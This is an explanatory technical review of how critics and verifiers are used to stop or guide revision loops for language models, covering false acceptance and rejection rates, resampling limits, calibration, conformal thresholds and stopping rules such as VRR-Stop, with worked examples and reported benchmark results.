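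Even o4-mini lost accuracy on all three question sets, because it started above the break-even baseline each time. Ming and colleagues tested invented arguments with different combinations of model, question set and critic style, and accuracy rose in only one. Gemma 3 12B went from 32.6% to 36.7% on GPQA when the critic wrote in a more conversational style. Its baseline was unusually low, and switching at random to one of the other three options would correct a third of wrong answers.

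GPT-4o's accuracy on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, fell from 96.5% to 76.0% when the critic's feedback was only that the answer seemed wrong, with no argument. When the objections continued for four rounds, GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-32B often alternated between correct and wrong answers, so the final answer could depend on when the exchange ended. This pattern was not among the most common ones for o4-mini.

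A stronger critic did more harm than a weaker one. Qwen2.5-32B scored 95.3% on ARC-Challenge without a critic, but its score fell to 68.0% after objections from another copy of itself and to 60.4% after objections from GPT-4.1. The ability that makes a strong model's valid critiques useful may also make its false ones more convincing, so a stronger critic helps only if it also makes fewer false objections.

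Ming and colleagues also built WAFER-QA, a benchmark of 1,282 questions in which the critic quotes real web pages that support a different answer. Accuracy dropped by more than 50% for most of the stronger models, with o4-mini the exception. Some of that loss may be reasonable, because they kept only questions for which a search repeatedly found plausible evidence for another answer. This favours questions that could have more than one defensible answer. For example, one question asks which product manufacturers can make from petroleum. The correct answer is plastic soda bottles, but the critic points out that producing aluminium cans also uses a petroleum product.

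### Revising or trying again

Revision should also be compared with simply asking the generator again. A fresh attempt fixes some failures by luck, so the correction rate from revision means little unless we also know the rate from fresh attempts.

Vasudev and colleagues' data allow a rough comparison between the critic's interventions and a fresh run. With two ordinary runs per HotPotQA question and a perfect choice between them, Qwen's success rate would rise from 57.0% to 68.0%. About 11 questions in 100 would therefore fail in the first run and succeed in the second, so a fresh run would correct about 26% of failures. By symmetry, it would also turn about 11 successes into failures per 100 questions. In the run described earlier, the critic's interventions led to 7 recoveries and 11 disruptions, so they rescued fewer failures than a fresh run would have and did about as much damage.

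Choosing perfectly between two complete runs also led to higher success rates than using a perfect critic that rolled back only failing runs. The rates were 68.0% versus 64.7% for Qwen, 77.0% versus 75.0% for GLM, and 75.0% versus 68.0% for MiniMax. But a second complete run usually takes more compute than a few rollbacks, and no real critic chooses perfectly.

Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues (2026) found in *Refining Over Resampling* that revising solutions helped in mathematics. Their system wrote eight solutions to each problem, used the same model to rework, criticise and correct each one four times, and then took the most common final answer. They compared this with a majority vote over eight unrevised solutions, and with using a 32-billion-parameter reward model to pick the best of eight.

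On MATH-500, Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 29.4% with the majority vote, 29.6% with the reward model and 58.0% with revision. The stronger Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 79.0%, 81.0% and 81.6% with the same methods. But Llama 3.1 8B did slightly better on OlympiadBench with the reward model (24.0%) than with revision (22.5%).

These comparisons give each method the same number of initial solutions but different amounts of computing. Writing a solution takes one call, and revising it takes three more in each of four rounds, for a total of 13. Eight revised solutions therefore take 104 calls, compared with 8 for the majority vote, and the prompts are longer. Bilal and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test majority voting with the same total amount of computing.

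They do give a reason to expect little from more samples. On AIME 2024, going from 2 to 32 solutions raised the number of distinct lines of reasoning only from about 1.2 to 2.5. But this does not replace comparing the revisions with a majority vote over as many samples as the same amount of computing could generate.

The written critique added little in this system. Qwen2.5-1.5B reached 55.6% on MATH-500 when it reworked and corrected its solutions without one, so the critique accounted for 2.4 points of the 28.6-point gain over majority voting. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the critique added 1.2 points.

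Fresh sampling also keeps the original answer available, so it does damage only if the system then chooses a worse one. Reitich had Llama 3.2 write two answers to each of 1,319 GSM8K problems and Qwen 2.5 choose between them. Compared with always using the first answer, this corrected about 12% of wrong answers and replaced only about 1.6% of correct ones with wrong ones, raising accuracy from 71.8% to 74.0%. The break-even baseline was about 88%, far higher than for most of the revisions described above.

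The damage rate is low partly because of the order of the answers. In a smaller test with four answers to each of 200 problems, the original answer always came first, and Qwen picked it 79% of the time. When Reitich shuffled the answers, Qwen still favoured the first one, but this was usually no longer the original. The correction rate rose from about 26% to 35%, and the damage rate from 1.7% to 8.4%.

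## Why can a score that ranks answers well still fail as a signal to stop?

Suppose a critic scores three answers to a problem 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, and their true chances of being correct are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1. The critic ranks the answers correctly, so a system that returns the highest-scoring one makes the best available choice and is right half the time. A loop that stops at the first answer scoring at least 0.7 would accept whichever answer came first. If each is equally likely to come first, the loop is right only 30% of the time.

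A threshold of 0.9 would work better on this problem, but the same threshold also has to work on other problems. On an easier one, an answer that scores 0.7 might have a 95% chance of being correct, and the stricter threshold would trigger a revision that could make it wrong. A critic can rank answers to one problem well just by scoring them in the right order, but a fixed stopping threshold also requires a given score to mean the same chance of being correct on every problem.

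Better ranking may therefore not help a critic decide when to stop. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had GPT-5 score four responses to each of 5,000 chatbot prompts from 0 to 100. GPT-5 used only about 20 different values, and about two-thirds of the pairs that Landesberg compared were tied. Its picks achieved 21% of the improvement that perfect choices would have made over random ones. In a separate test with two responses per prompt, asking GPT-5 directly which was better raised this figure from 21% to 61%. But a comparison doesn't show when to stop, because the better of two responses may still be wrong.

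### A weak ranker that works as a stop signal

*RubricRefine* (LeVine, Evers and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for agents that write short programs to call software tools, such as a hotel-booking service. A model reads the task and the tools' documentation and writes a rubric, a checklist of what a correct program must do. The same model then marks each item pass or fail and gives the program a score from 1 to 10. The generator revises the program until it scores 10 or has gone through five rounds of revision. The system then runs only the best-scoring version.

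Gemma-4-26B, an open model, solved 50% of the tasks in the M3ToolEval benchmark in a single attempt. Choosing the highest-scoring of five independent programs also solved 50%, but revising with RubricRefine solved 85%. In the revision loop, programs that scored about 6 were correct 60% of the time, while those that scored about 8 were never correct. Ranking these programs by score would put the incorrect ones first, but the loop revises both groups. Only a score of 10 has to be reliable, because the loop stops there, and programs with that score were correct 87% of the time.

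The success rates exaggerate the contrast between ranking and stopping. Gemma's scores had an AUROC of 0.795 on programs from the revision loop, about the same as GPT-4.1-mini's (0.796), but only 0.700 on independent programs. Selection also had few correct programs to choose from. In travel planning, Gemma's single attempts succeeded only 2–3% of the time, so five attempts rarely included one.

Even a score of 10 was less reliable for the independent programs, which were correct 77% of the time they received it. In travel planning, all 13 of the selected programs that scored 10 were wrong. LeVine and colleagues conclude that the top score's reliability depended on both the critic and the revision process. A developer who measures that reliability on fresh answers therefore cannot assume it will be the same for revised ones, or the reverse.

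The loop usually stopped early. The table shows the round in which it ended for four of the seven models tested, counting the first program as round 1.

| Last round | GPT-4.1 | Gemma-4-26B | Qwen3.6-27B | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | 31% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 56% | 66% | 97% | 99% |
| 3 | 6% | 4% | 3% | 1% |
| 4 or 5 | 2% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Tasks solved | 85% | 85% | 84% | 88% |

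Nearly all the runs that ended in the first two rounds had reached a score of 10. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, 99% of runs ended within two rounds, yet 12% of tasks failed, so most of the failed programs must have scored 10. The critic helped remove many errors, but its scores gave almost no sign of those that remained.

A perfect score also shows only that a program matches the documentation. When LeVine and colleagues replaced the parameter names in the documentation with wrong ones, GPT-4o's success rate with RubricRefine fell from 83% to 42%, compared with 60% without a critic. The rubric required the wrong names, so the loop rewrote correct calls to use them.

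### How likely is an accepted answer to be correct?

Suppose a critic's false acceptance and false rejection rates are both 0.1. If a generator gets 500 of 1,000 answers right, the critic accepts 450 correct answers and 50 wrong ones, so 90% of the accepted answers are correct. If the generator gets only 50 right, the critic accepts 45 correct answers and 95 wrong ones, and only 32% of the accepted answers are correct. In general,

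P(correct | accepted) = p(1 − FR) / [p(1 − FR) + (1 − p)FA].

It is easier to see the critic's contribution by writing the formula as odds:

odds after acceptance = p / (1 − p) × (1 − FR) / FA.

Acceptance by this critic multiplies the odds that an answer is correct by 9, from 1:1 to 9:1 in the first case and from 1:19 to 9:19 in the second. For 90% of accepted answers to be correct in the second case, it would have to multiply the odds by 171. With FR still at 0.1, that requires an FA of about 0.005.

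Two critics with the same J can have very different multipliers. A critic that accepts 1% of wrong answers (FA = 0.01) and rejects 50% of correct ones (FR = 0.50) multiplies the odds that an accepted answer is correct by 50. If the two rates are swapped, the multiplier is only about 2. The model-written checkers in *VerifierBench* erred in the safer direction for stopping, accepting 4% to 21% of wrong solutions and rejecting 30% to 79% of correct ones across 19 models.

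Critics can be much weaker than the one in the example. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, analysed the verdicts of eight model judges on answers by Llama 3.1 70B. On MATH-500, a judge picked at random accepted 93.1% of correct answers and 50.7% of wrong ones, so its acceptance multiplies the odds that an answer is correct by only 1.84. A majority vote over nine such verdicts accepted slightly more of both, and the multiplier fell to 1.79. A third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges, and voting cannot remove an error that most judges share. Voting did help on the science questions in GPQA, where it reduced acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter and raised acceptance of correct ones by 7%.

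The multiplier also changes with the generator. Iyengar compared wrong answers from Llama 3.1 70B and Llama 3.1 8B using 19 reward models, each with a fixed threshold. With 16 of them, the larger model's wrong answers passed more often. After Iyengar reset the threshold for each generator so that 90% of its correct answers passed, the larger model's wrong answers passed more often with only 9 of the 19. A developer who replaces the generator should therefore reset the threshold.

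### Trying until the critic accepts

A system can respond to a rejection by asking the generator for a new, independent answer. For a single task, Iyengar gives the chance of returning a correct answer within N attempts as

(a / s) × [1 − (1 − s)^N],

where a = p(1 − FR) is the chance that an attempt is both correct and accepted, and s = a + (1 − p)FA is the chance that the critic accepts it. The bracket is the chance that the critic accepts at least one attempt, and it grows towards 1. The first factor, a / s, is the chance that an accepted answer is correct, and it does not depend on N. A twentieth attempt comes from the same generator and faces the same critic as the first, so the critic's acceptance is no better evidence than before.

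With p = 0.05 and both error rates at 0.1, the results are:

| Attempts allowed | At least one correct answer exists | Returns a correct answer | Returns a wrong answer | Returns nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% | 4.5% | 9.5% | 86.0% |
| 4 | 18.5% | 14.6% | 30.7% | 54.7% |
| 20 | 64.2% | 30.6% | 64.5% | 4.9% |
| 50 | 92.3% | 32.1% | 67.8% | 0.1% |

The main effect of allowing more attempts is that the loop returns an answer where it would otherwise have returned none, and about two-thirds of those answers are wrong. The generator would almost certainly produce a correct answer somewhere in 50 attempts, but the loop usually stops on a wrong one first.

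Across a set of tasks, later acceptances are less reliable because the tasks that remain unsolved tend to be hard. Suppose the same critic checks a generator that succeeds 50% of the time on half the tasks and 5% on the rest. An answer accepted on the first attempt is correct 77% of the time, compared with 56% on the fourth attempt, 49% on the fifth and 34% on the tenth.

In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) measured this effect with unit tests in place of a critic. They generated at least 200 programs per task for HumanEval, a set of short Python problems, and 50 per task for the similar MBPP. They accepted programs that passed the benchmarks' original tests and used much larger test suites to check correctness. The share of wrong programs among those returned rose with the number of attempts. For several weaker models, even the programs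 that passed the original tests were correct less often than GPT-4o's first attempts, so no number of attempts could have matched GPT-4o's first-attempt accuracy.

They then gave each correct program a value of 1 and each wrong one a penalty of k. Another attempt is worthwhile only if an accepted answer would be correct with probability above k / (1 + k). In the example with two kinds of task, that means stopping after four attempts if k = 1 and making none if k = 4. For the four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models in the experiment, the best limit at k = 4 was five attempts or fewer, even when computing was free. For smaller k, the best limit varied widely, and for the Code Llama models it could be much higher.

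Iyengar's results on the same benchmark don't contradict those of Stroebl and colleagues, because they measure different things. Iyengar reports the false acceptance rate, which is the share of wrong programs that passed HumanEval's original tests. It was 1.5% for Vicuna-7B, a weak model, and 31% for GPT-4o. Stroebl and colleagues measured the share of accepted programs that were wrong. The stronger model's errors are harder for the tests to catch, but they can still be a smaller share of the accepted programs because it makes far fewer of them. If a generator is right 90% of the time and 31% of its wrong programs pass, only 3% of the passing programs are wrong. If it is right 5% of the time and 1.5% of its wrong programs pass, 22% are wrong.

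### What a stricter threshold can achieve

Extra attempts can still improve accuracy if the developer also makes the critic's threshold stricter. The critic takes an average of 1 / s attempts to accept an answer, or about 7 in the example above. With a stricter threshold, it accepts fewer answers, so the loop takes longer, but the accepted answers may be more reliable.

Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ROC-n-reroll*, worked out how far this can go. The ROC curve plots the share of correct answers that a critic accepts against the share of wrong ones, for every possible threshold. They proved that, for a given question, the accuracy of resampling depends only on p and this curve. As the threshold rises, both shares usually shrink towards zero, and accuracy approaches

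λp / (λp + 1 − p),

where λ is the slope of the curve at its strict end. A slope of 20 means that the strictest thresholds accept correct answers at 20 times the rate of wrong ones. With p = 0.05, accuracy then levels off at 51%. It reaches 100% only if the slope is infinite, for example because some correct answers score higher than every wrong one.

As N grows, best-of-N approaches the same limit. Stopping at the first answer above the threshold is at least as accurate as best-of-N for the same average number of attempts, provided that the ROC curve gets steadily flatter as the threshold falls. This is an advantage when attempts are expensive, as an agent's can be, but only if the developer can find the right threshold.

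AUROC is a poor guide to the limit on accuracy as more answers are sampled. It follows from Dorner and colleagues' formula that choosing the better-scored of two answers raises accuracy by exactly p(1 − p)(2 × AUROC − 1), where p is the accuracy of a single answer. But the limit depends on the slope at one end of the ROC curve, while AUROC averages over the whole curve. Two critics with the same AUROC can therefore give the same gain from a second answer but level off at very different accuracies.

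Experiments with Qwen3-1.7B as the generator confirmed this. On one grade-school problem, best-of-N accuracy was almost the same for different critics up to three answers, then diverged. Across GSM8K, critics with 4 billion and 32 billion parameters performed equally well with few attempts but differed with more. A trial with few attempts may therefore fail to show where accuracy will level off.

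When a critic's scores guide the search for a solution, more computing can reverse the critic's benefit. In *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, Yu, Li and Wang (2025) tested two 7-billion-parameter generators and found that guided search beat plain repeated sampling with few samples but fell behind as the number of samples grew.

The best threshold also depends on how many attempts remain. Iyengar examined a critic that estimated the probability that each patch for a software issue was correct. With one attempt per issue, requiring a score of at least 0.5 lowered the share of issues solved from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the critic rejected correct patches and there were no other attempts to replace them. The best policy used no threshold for one attempt, a lenient threshold for two, and a stricter one for four or more. This comparison treats returning no patch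 as no better than returning a wrong one, so a developer who prefers no patch to a wrong one might want the threshold even for a single attempt.

### How well calibrated are critics?

A fixed threshold would be much safer if a critic's scores were calibrated on each kind of task. Researchers usually take the critic's confidence either from a number it writes, such as "80% sure", or from the probability it assigns to the token that gives its verdict. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out that a model can be well calibrated by one of these measures and poorly calibrated by the other.

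The confidence scores that models write out tend to be high and coarse. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) cites a 2024 finding by Xiong and colleagues that these scores fell mostly between 80% and 100%, usually in multiples of five. Token probabilities can be even less useful. *VERDI* (Qi, Dantsev and Sun, 2026) reports that they rise above 0.999 when a judge writes its verdict in a structured format. For three Qwen3.5 models, they were often higher when the verdict was wrong, with an AUROC of 0.32 to 0.49 for separating right from wrong verdicts, so raising the threshold would tend to keep the wrong ones.

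Qi and colleagues instead estimated confidence from the judge's written reasoning, for example from whether its individual checks agreed with its final verdict. This raised the AUROC to between 0.56 and 0.70 for the Qwen models. For GPT-5.4-mini, the AUROC was between 0.66 and 0.80.

Neither stated confidence nor token probability is consistently better calibrated. When Landesberg asked GPT-5 for the probability that one response was better than another, the average calibration error was 0.12, compared with 0.27 for token probabilities. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026) found the reverse when seven models answered multiple-choice questions in African languages, with an expected calibration error of 0.56 for stated confidence and 0.43 for token probabilities. In English, the two were about equal. These models were rating their own answers, but a critic that works in several languages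 may have the same problem.

Some critics give scores that help with ranking but not with setting a threshold. In *Rethinking LLM Verification* (2026), DeepSeek-R1 was right about medical claims more often when its confidence was higher, but its confidence values did not always match its accuracy. *HALLMARK* (2026) found that the confidence scores of two open-weight models used to check citations were effectively uninformative, so they would help with neither.

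The figures are especially poor for small models. In *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, Afrin and Shihab (2026) had eight open models with 1.1 to 7 billion parameters judge answers to eight kinds of task, from arithmetic to summarisation. The models' Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for correct, 0 for wrong), averaged 0.414. Lower is better, and giving every answer a probability of 0.5 would have scored 0.25.

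A low calibration error can also be misleading. *TCSAlgBench* (2026) asked models to prove research-level results in theoretical computer science and state their confidence in each proof. At one reasoning setting, Claude Opus 4.8 had a calibration error of 2.0%, but an external verifier accepted only 2.3% of its proofs. At the same setting, GPT-5.5 had a calibration error of 19.1%, and the verifier accepted 10.8% of its proofs. The paper notes that Opus could have achieved its low error just by giving nearly every proof a low confidence.

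### What recalibration can guarantee

Recalibration uses labelled examples to convert a critic's raw scores into better probabilities. Temperature scaling, which Vasudev and colleagues used for their agent critic, can never move a score across 0.5. If a critic gives every answer at least 0.8 and only 30% are correct, temperature scaling alone cannot repair the scores. Platt scaling also adds a shift:

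log-odds of the new score = a × (log-odds of the old score) + b.

If *a* is above zero, AUROC again stays the same. Both methods can work well on tasks like those in the labelled sample. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports near-perfect calibration after temperature scaling for a trained judge. But that judge compares answers with a reference, which a critic deciding when to stop often doesn't have.

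Afrin and Shihab fitted score corrections on one kind of task and applied them to another, in 1,176 combinations of judge, generator and tasks. Platt scaling fitted on the old task had a harm rate, their measure of how often a correction backfires, of 0.34. Temperature scaling fitted on only 16 labelled answers from the new task had a harm rate of 0.09.

Unlabelled answers cannot provide the same assurance. Suppose answers scored 0.8 on a new task could be correct either half the time or all the time, and nothing in the questions, answers or scores shows which. Whatever probability the correction assigns will be off by at least 0.25 in one of the two cases. Afrin and Shihab prove a general result of this kind. Reweighting the old examples to resemble the new ones can work only if similar answers are equally likely to be correct on both tasks and the old examples cover the new ones. A developer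 would need labels from the new task to check the first condition.

Conformal methods offer a more exact guarantee without assuming that the scores are probabilities. Suppose a developer collects 99 wrong answers and sets the critic to accept only answers that score above the fifth-highest of them. A new wrong answer from the same source is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking of all 100, so its chance of ranking in the top five and being accepted is at most 5%. This holds for any critic, although a poor one will also reject most correct answers.

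The guarantee covers only the false acceptance rate, so accepted answers can still be unreliable. If 5% of answers are correct, and the critic accepts 5% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of correct ones, more than half of the accepted answers are wrong. The guarantee also applies to one answer at a time. If a generator makes 20 independent attempts at a problem it cannot solve, and each has a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. The 5% rate is also an average over the mix of tasks, so it might be 1% on easy problems and 9% on hard ones.

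If the tasks change, a new wrong answer is no longer equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking, and the 5% limit no longer holds. The same can happen if the developer replaces the generator or starts applying the threshold to revised answers instead of first attempts. The labelled examples should therefore come from the loop where the critic will be used, with the same generator and at the stage where the critic's verdict can stop the loop.

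## How can a revision loop work out when to stop?

Most revision loops follow one of four stopping rules. They stop after a fixed number of rounds, the first time the critic accepts the answer, when a majority of the critic's verdicts on the same answer accept it, or when a score reaches a threshold. The score is either the share of verdicts that accept the answer or the critic's stated confidence. None of these rules accounts for how likely the next revision is to fix or break the answer.

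Any fixed number of rounds is too few for some problems and too many for others. In *SVR* (Chen, Lin and Wang, 2026), a small model, Qwen3.5-2B, revised its answers to mathematics problems for ten rounds. On GSM8K, it gave the correct answer in at least one round on 92.5% of the problems, but its tenth answer was correct on only 73.6%.

A loop that stops the first time the critic accepts a draft relies on a single judgement, and many critics accept too readily. *ATLAS* (2026) tested a version of Self-Refine, a method in which a model criticises and rewrites its own drafts. The critic accepted the first draft on most questions, so the loop usually ended without any revision.

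Asking the critic for several verdicts on each answer reduces the effect of a single unlucky one. But a majority of rejections is a reason to revise only if the generator can fix what the critic rejects. Requiring more acceptances before stopping sends back more correct answers. For example, if a critic wrongly rejects 17.7% of correct answers (an FR of 0.177) and its verdicts are independent, requiring at least seven acceptances out of eight sends back 43% of correct answers.

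### Comparing a belief with a boundary

VRR-Stop, which Wu and colleagues published in July 2026, accounts for the effect of the next revision. (VRR stands for "verify-repair-repeat".) The loop keeps a running estimate, or belief, of the probability that the current answer is correct. It applies the break-even condition to that one answer instead of a whole set. It revises the answer while the belief is below c / (c + d) and stops otherwise.

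The rule needs estimates of c, d, FA, FR and the share of first answers that are correct, which serves as the starting belief. Wu and colleagues estimated c and d from up to 300 labelled pairs of answers, each pair showing an answer before and after a revision. They estimated FA and FR without labels, from the critic's repeated verdicts on each answer. They used a standard algorithm, expectation–maximisation, to split the answers into those the critic accepted often and those it accepted rarely, and treated the first group as correct.

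In each round, the critic gives several verdicts on the current answer. As before, each acceptance multiplies the odds by (1 − FR) / FA, and each rejection multiplies them by FR / (1 − FA).

In this example, the starting belief is 0.6, FA = 0.3, FR = 0.2, c = 0.3, d = 0.1, and each round has four verdicts. The boundary is 0.3 / 0.4 = 0.75. Each acceptance multiplies the odds by 8/3, and each rejection multiplies them by 2/7. Three acceptances and one rejection raise the odds from 1.5 to 1.5 × (8/3)³ × 2/7 = 8.1, or a belief of 0.89.

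| Acceptances out of 4 | Belief | Chance of being correct after a revision | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.99 | 0.89 | stop |
| 3 | 0.89 | 0.83 | stop |
| 2 | 0.47 | 0.58 | revise |
| 1 | 0.09 | 0.35 | revise |
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.31 | revise |

If two verdicts are "accept", the loop revises the answer and starts the next round with a belief of 0.58, which it updates using four new verdicts on the revised answer. It stops when the belief reaches the boundary or no rounds are left.

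With these rates, 600 of 1,000 first answers are correct. Revising all of them once would raise the number to 660, while revising only those with two or fewer acceptances would raise it to 699. Selective revision does better almost entirely because it leaves most of the correct answers unchanged.

FA and FR don't appear in the boundary, because it depends only on what happens to an answer when the generator revises it. They affect how reliably the loop can determine which side of the boundary it is on. With FA = 0.5 and FR = 0.4, the boundary is still 0.75, but three acceptances now give a belief of only 0.67, and a fourth raises it to 0.76. A correct answer gets four acceptances only 13% of the time, so the loop would revise most of the correct answers. A worse critic may also move the boundary indirectly, since c and d depend on the feedback the generator receives.

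Because each revision takes time and compute, a developer can also require it to raise the chance of success by at least τ. The boundary then falls to (c − τ) / (c + d). In the example, requiring a gain of 0.05 lowers it to 0.625.

### How VRR-Stop performed

Wu and colleagues tested the rule on mathematics, programming and tool use, with open models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. The same model usually wrote, judged and revised the answers. The critic gave eight verdicts per round, and the loop could make up to five revisions. The researchers estimated the rates on four-fifths of the problems and applied the rule to the remaining fifth, repeating this with a different fifth each time until they had tested the rule on every problem.

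The "stress" settings were designed to make revision harmful. They changed a number or condition in the reviser's copy of the problem, while the critic and the grader used the original. In one problem, a charge for every 10 minutes became a charge for every 17 minutes. The first answer, $75, was correct, but only four of eight verdicts accepted it. The reviser then worked competently from the altered problem and got $40, which six of eight verdicts accepted.

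The table shows the results for 500 GSM8K problems in the stress setting with Qwen2.5-3B.

| Stopping rule | Share correct | Average revisions |
|---|---|---|
| No revision | 0.700 | 0 |
| Majority of verdicts accept | 0.690 | 0.92 |
| At least 85% of verdicts accept | 0.562 | 1.92 |
| Five fixed rounds | 0.116 | 5 |
| VRR-Stop | 0.722 | 0.72 |
| VRR-Stop with the true rates | 0.694 | 0.89 |

The paper's headline gain of 60.6 percentage points is measured against a loop that always runs five rounds, regardless of the critic, and keeps applying sabotaged revisions. The gain over no revision was 2.2 points (95% confidence interval −0.4 to 4.8), so it is unclear whether the rule helped.

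This small gain may be partly luck. The rule scored slightly below no revision when Wu and colleagues gave it the true rates, and also when they estimated FA and FR from labelled answers (0.690). The estimate of FA made without labels was 0.19 too low, which made acceptances look more convincing than they were. The loop therefore stopped sooner, which happened to be the right choice.

They also tested a fallback, VRR-Guard, that uses none of the estimated rates. It keeps the first answer unless a later version gets at least five more acceptances out of eight than the first did, so it never replaces an answer that starts with four or more. The next table compares both methods in seven settings. BFCL is a benchmark of calls to software tools.

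| Setting | Boundary | No revision | Five rounds | VRR-Stop | VRR-Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Qwen2.5-3B, unaltered | 0.95 | 0.740 | 0.875 | 0.845 | 0.810 |
| GSM8K, Qwen2.5-3B, stress | 0.29 | 0.700 | 0.116 | 0.722 | 0.742 |
| GSM8K, Qwen2.5-7B, stress | 0.00 | 0.875 | 0.075 | 0.875 | 0.875 |
| GSM8K, Mistral-7B, stress | 0.02 | 0.507 | 0.047 | 0.463 | 0.487 |
| GSM8K, Llama-3-8B, stress | 0.05 | 0.803 | 0.057 | 0.223 | 0.793 |
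| MATH-500, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.03 | 0.798 | 0.150 | 0.798 | 0.796 |
| BFCL, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.19 | 0.812 | 0.372 | 0.782 | 0.810 |

In the first setting, where the reviser saw the real problem, the damage rate was 0.02 and five fixed rounds did best. In the other six, the damage rate was between 0.62 and 0.94, far higher than most of the rates described earlier. The collapses are therefore better examples of what the rule must prevent than of how an ordinary loop would behave.

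A much simpler policy would have done about as well as VRR-Stop. A developer who knew c, d and the baseline could have applied the break-even condition once to each setting, choosing five rounds of revision in the first and none in the rest. This policy matches or beats VRR-Stop in six of the seven settings and trails it by 2.2 points in the other. Updating beliefs answer by answer should help more when the boundary splits the answers into two sizeable groups, as in the worked example. In most of these settings, the boundary was so low that almost no answer was worth revising.

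In another GSM8K test, five rounds of fixed revision lowered success from 0.727 to 0.097, even with a strong critic (J = 0.805). The critic was a process reward model, which scores individual steps of reasoning. Even a perfect critic could not have made the loop stop, because a loop with fixed rounds doesn't use the verdict to decide whether to revise. But VRR-Stop with the true rates also ended below the baseline, at 0.663.

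### When the critic cannot tell right from wrong

VRR-Stop failed badly with Llama-3-8B, whose verdicts carried almost no information (J = 0.03). Llama-3-8B accepted 39% of correct answers and 36% of wrong ones, so even eight acceptances in a row would only double the odds that an answer was correct. The right decision was still easy, because about 80% of the first answers were correct, far above the boundary of 0.05. When given the true acceptance rates, the rule made no net change to the success rate of 0.803.

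The collapse to 0.223 came from estimating the rates without labels. The algorithm put FR at 0.077 when it was really 0.609, so the loop treated each rejection as strong evidence of an error. If three of eight verdicts accept, which is typical for a correct answer from this critic, the true rates leave the belief at 0.80, but the estimated FR lowers it to about 0.002. The loop then revises and usually breaks the answer. (The paper's discussion says that the error made the belief too high, but its own formula implies the opposite.)

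The algorithm's estimate of FR got worse with more data, falling from 0.27 with 120 answers to 0.077 with 300, which was further from the true value. When a critic accepts correct and wrong answers at nearly the same rate, the two groups that the algorithm finds probably reflect some difference other than correctness. Wu and colleagues already had labelled answers for estimating c and d, so they could have avoided this failure with little extra work by using labels to estimate FA and FR as well.

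A bad estimate does harm only if it moves the belief across the boundary. For Mistral-7B, the estimate of FA was 0.66 too low, a larger error than for Llama, but VRR-Stop still scored 0.463, close to the 0.467 it scored with the true rates.

VRR-Guard scored no more than 2 points below the no-revision baseline in all seven settings, including 0.793 with Llama. The paper recommends switching to it when a test on labelled answers shows J near zero. The experiments ran the two methods separately on saved revisions, so they did not test a loop that switches between them automatically.

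### Verdicts that share the same mistakes

Multiplying the odds once per verdict assumes that the verdicts are independent, given whether the answer is correct. Repeated verdicts from one model are often far from independent, because an argument that fools the model once is likely to fool it again.

This assumption failed for Mistral. With the true rates, the loop needed at least five rejections out of eight before it revised a first answer. Mistral rejected 11% of correct answers, so if its verdicts had been independent, fewer than one correct answer in 1,000 would have received that many rejections. About 152 of the 300 first answers were correct, and the loop would probably have revised none of them. But success fell from 0.507 to 0.467, so revision must have spoiled at least 12 correct answers, which Mistral had evidently rejected repeatedly.

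Han (2026), in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, works out how much repeated acceptances are worth when some wrong answers are more convincing than others. Each wrong answer has its own chance α of being accepted. If m_k is the average of α^k over the wrong answers, and the critic never rejects a correct one, then after k acceptances in a row

P(correct) = p / [p + (1 − p)m_k].

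With independent verdicts, m_k is FA^k, which shrinks quickly. If α varies, m_k shrinks more slowly, because the wrong answers that pass the first few verdicts are mostly ones the critic reliably accepts. Han gives an example with p = 0.5, an average FA of 0.3 and a correlation of 0.3 between verdicts on the same wrong answer. After five acceptances, the independence formula gives a 99.8% probability that the answer is right, but accounting for the correlation lowers it to 95.3%. After ten acceptances, the probabilities are 99.999% and 98.2%.

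If the critic always accepts some wrong answers, no number of acceptances can bring the belief close to 1. In the worked example, an FA of 0.3 could mean that the critic always accepts a fifth of the wrong answers and accepts the rest 12.5% of the time. Four acceptances out of four would then give a belief of 0.75 instead of 0.99, which is barely enough to stop.

Requiring more acceptances can even make the accepted answers less reliable. In another of Han's examples, the critic accepts correct answers 2.2 times as often as wrong ones on average, but the wrong answers that almost always pass outnumber the correct ones that do. So as the number of required acceptances grows, the accepted answers are eventually nearly all wrong. These are mathematical results and simulations, but a developer can estimate the correlation from as few as two verdicts on each of the generator's own wrong answers.

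Tests on real models also show that extra votes soon stop helping. In *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026), one model judged each proof up to 64 times, with a threshold that rejected at most 5% of correct proofs. When the number of votes rose from 16 to 64, the share of flawed proofs it rejected fell from 41.4% to 39.7% on one set and stayed at 35.6% on another.

Using different models as critics helps less than you would expect from their number. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that a panel of nine judges provided as much information as about 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, that would have happened on less than one item. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) estimates that ten open-weight judges are worth about 3.5 independent ones, even when all ten agree. *A Model-Conditional Audit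 of Decision-Valid Quotienting for Repeated LLM Verifiers* (2026) therefore recommends measuring how much new information another call would add and comparing that with the benefit of spending the same budget on other items.

Some of the best-known proof-writing systems nevertheless stop only when every verdict on a proof is positive. Huang and Yang (2025), in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, required the critic to accept a proof five times out of five. The system solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad with each of Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 and GPT-5. They say that the critic seldom missed a serious error and that running it again would very likely catch one it had missed, but they did not measure its error rates.

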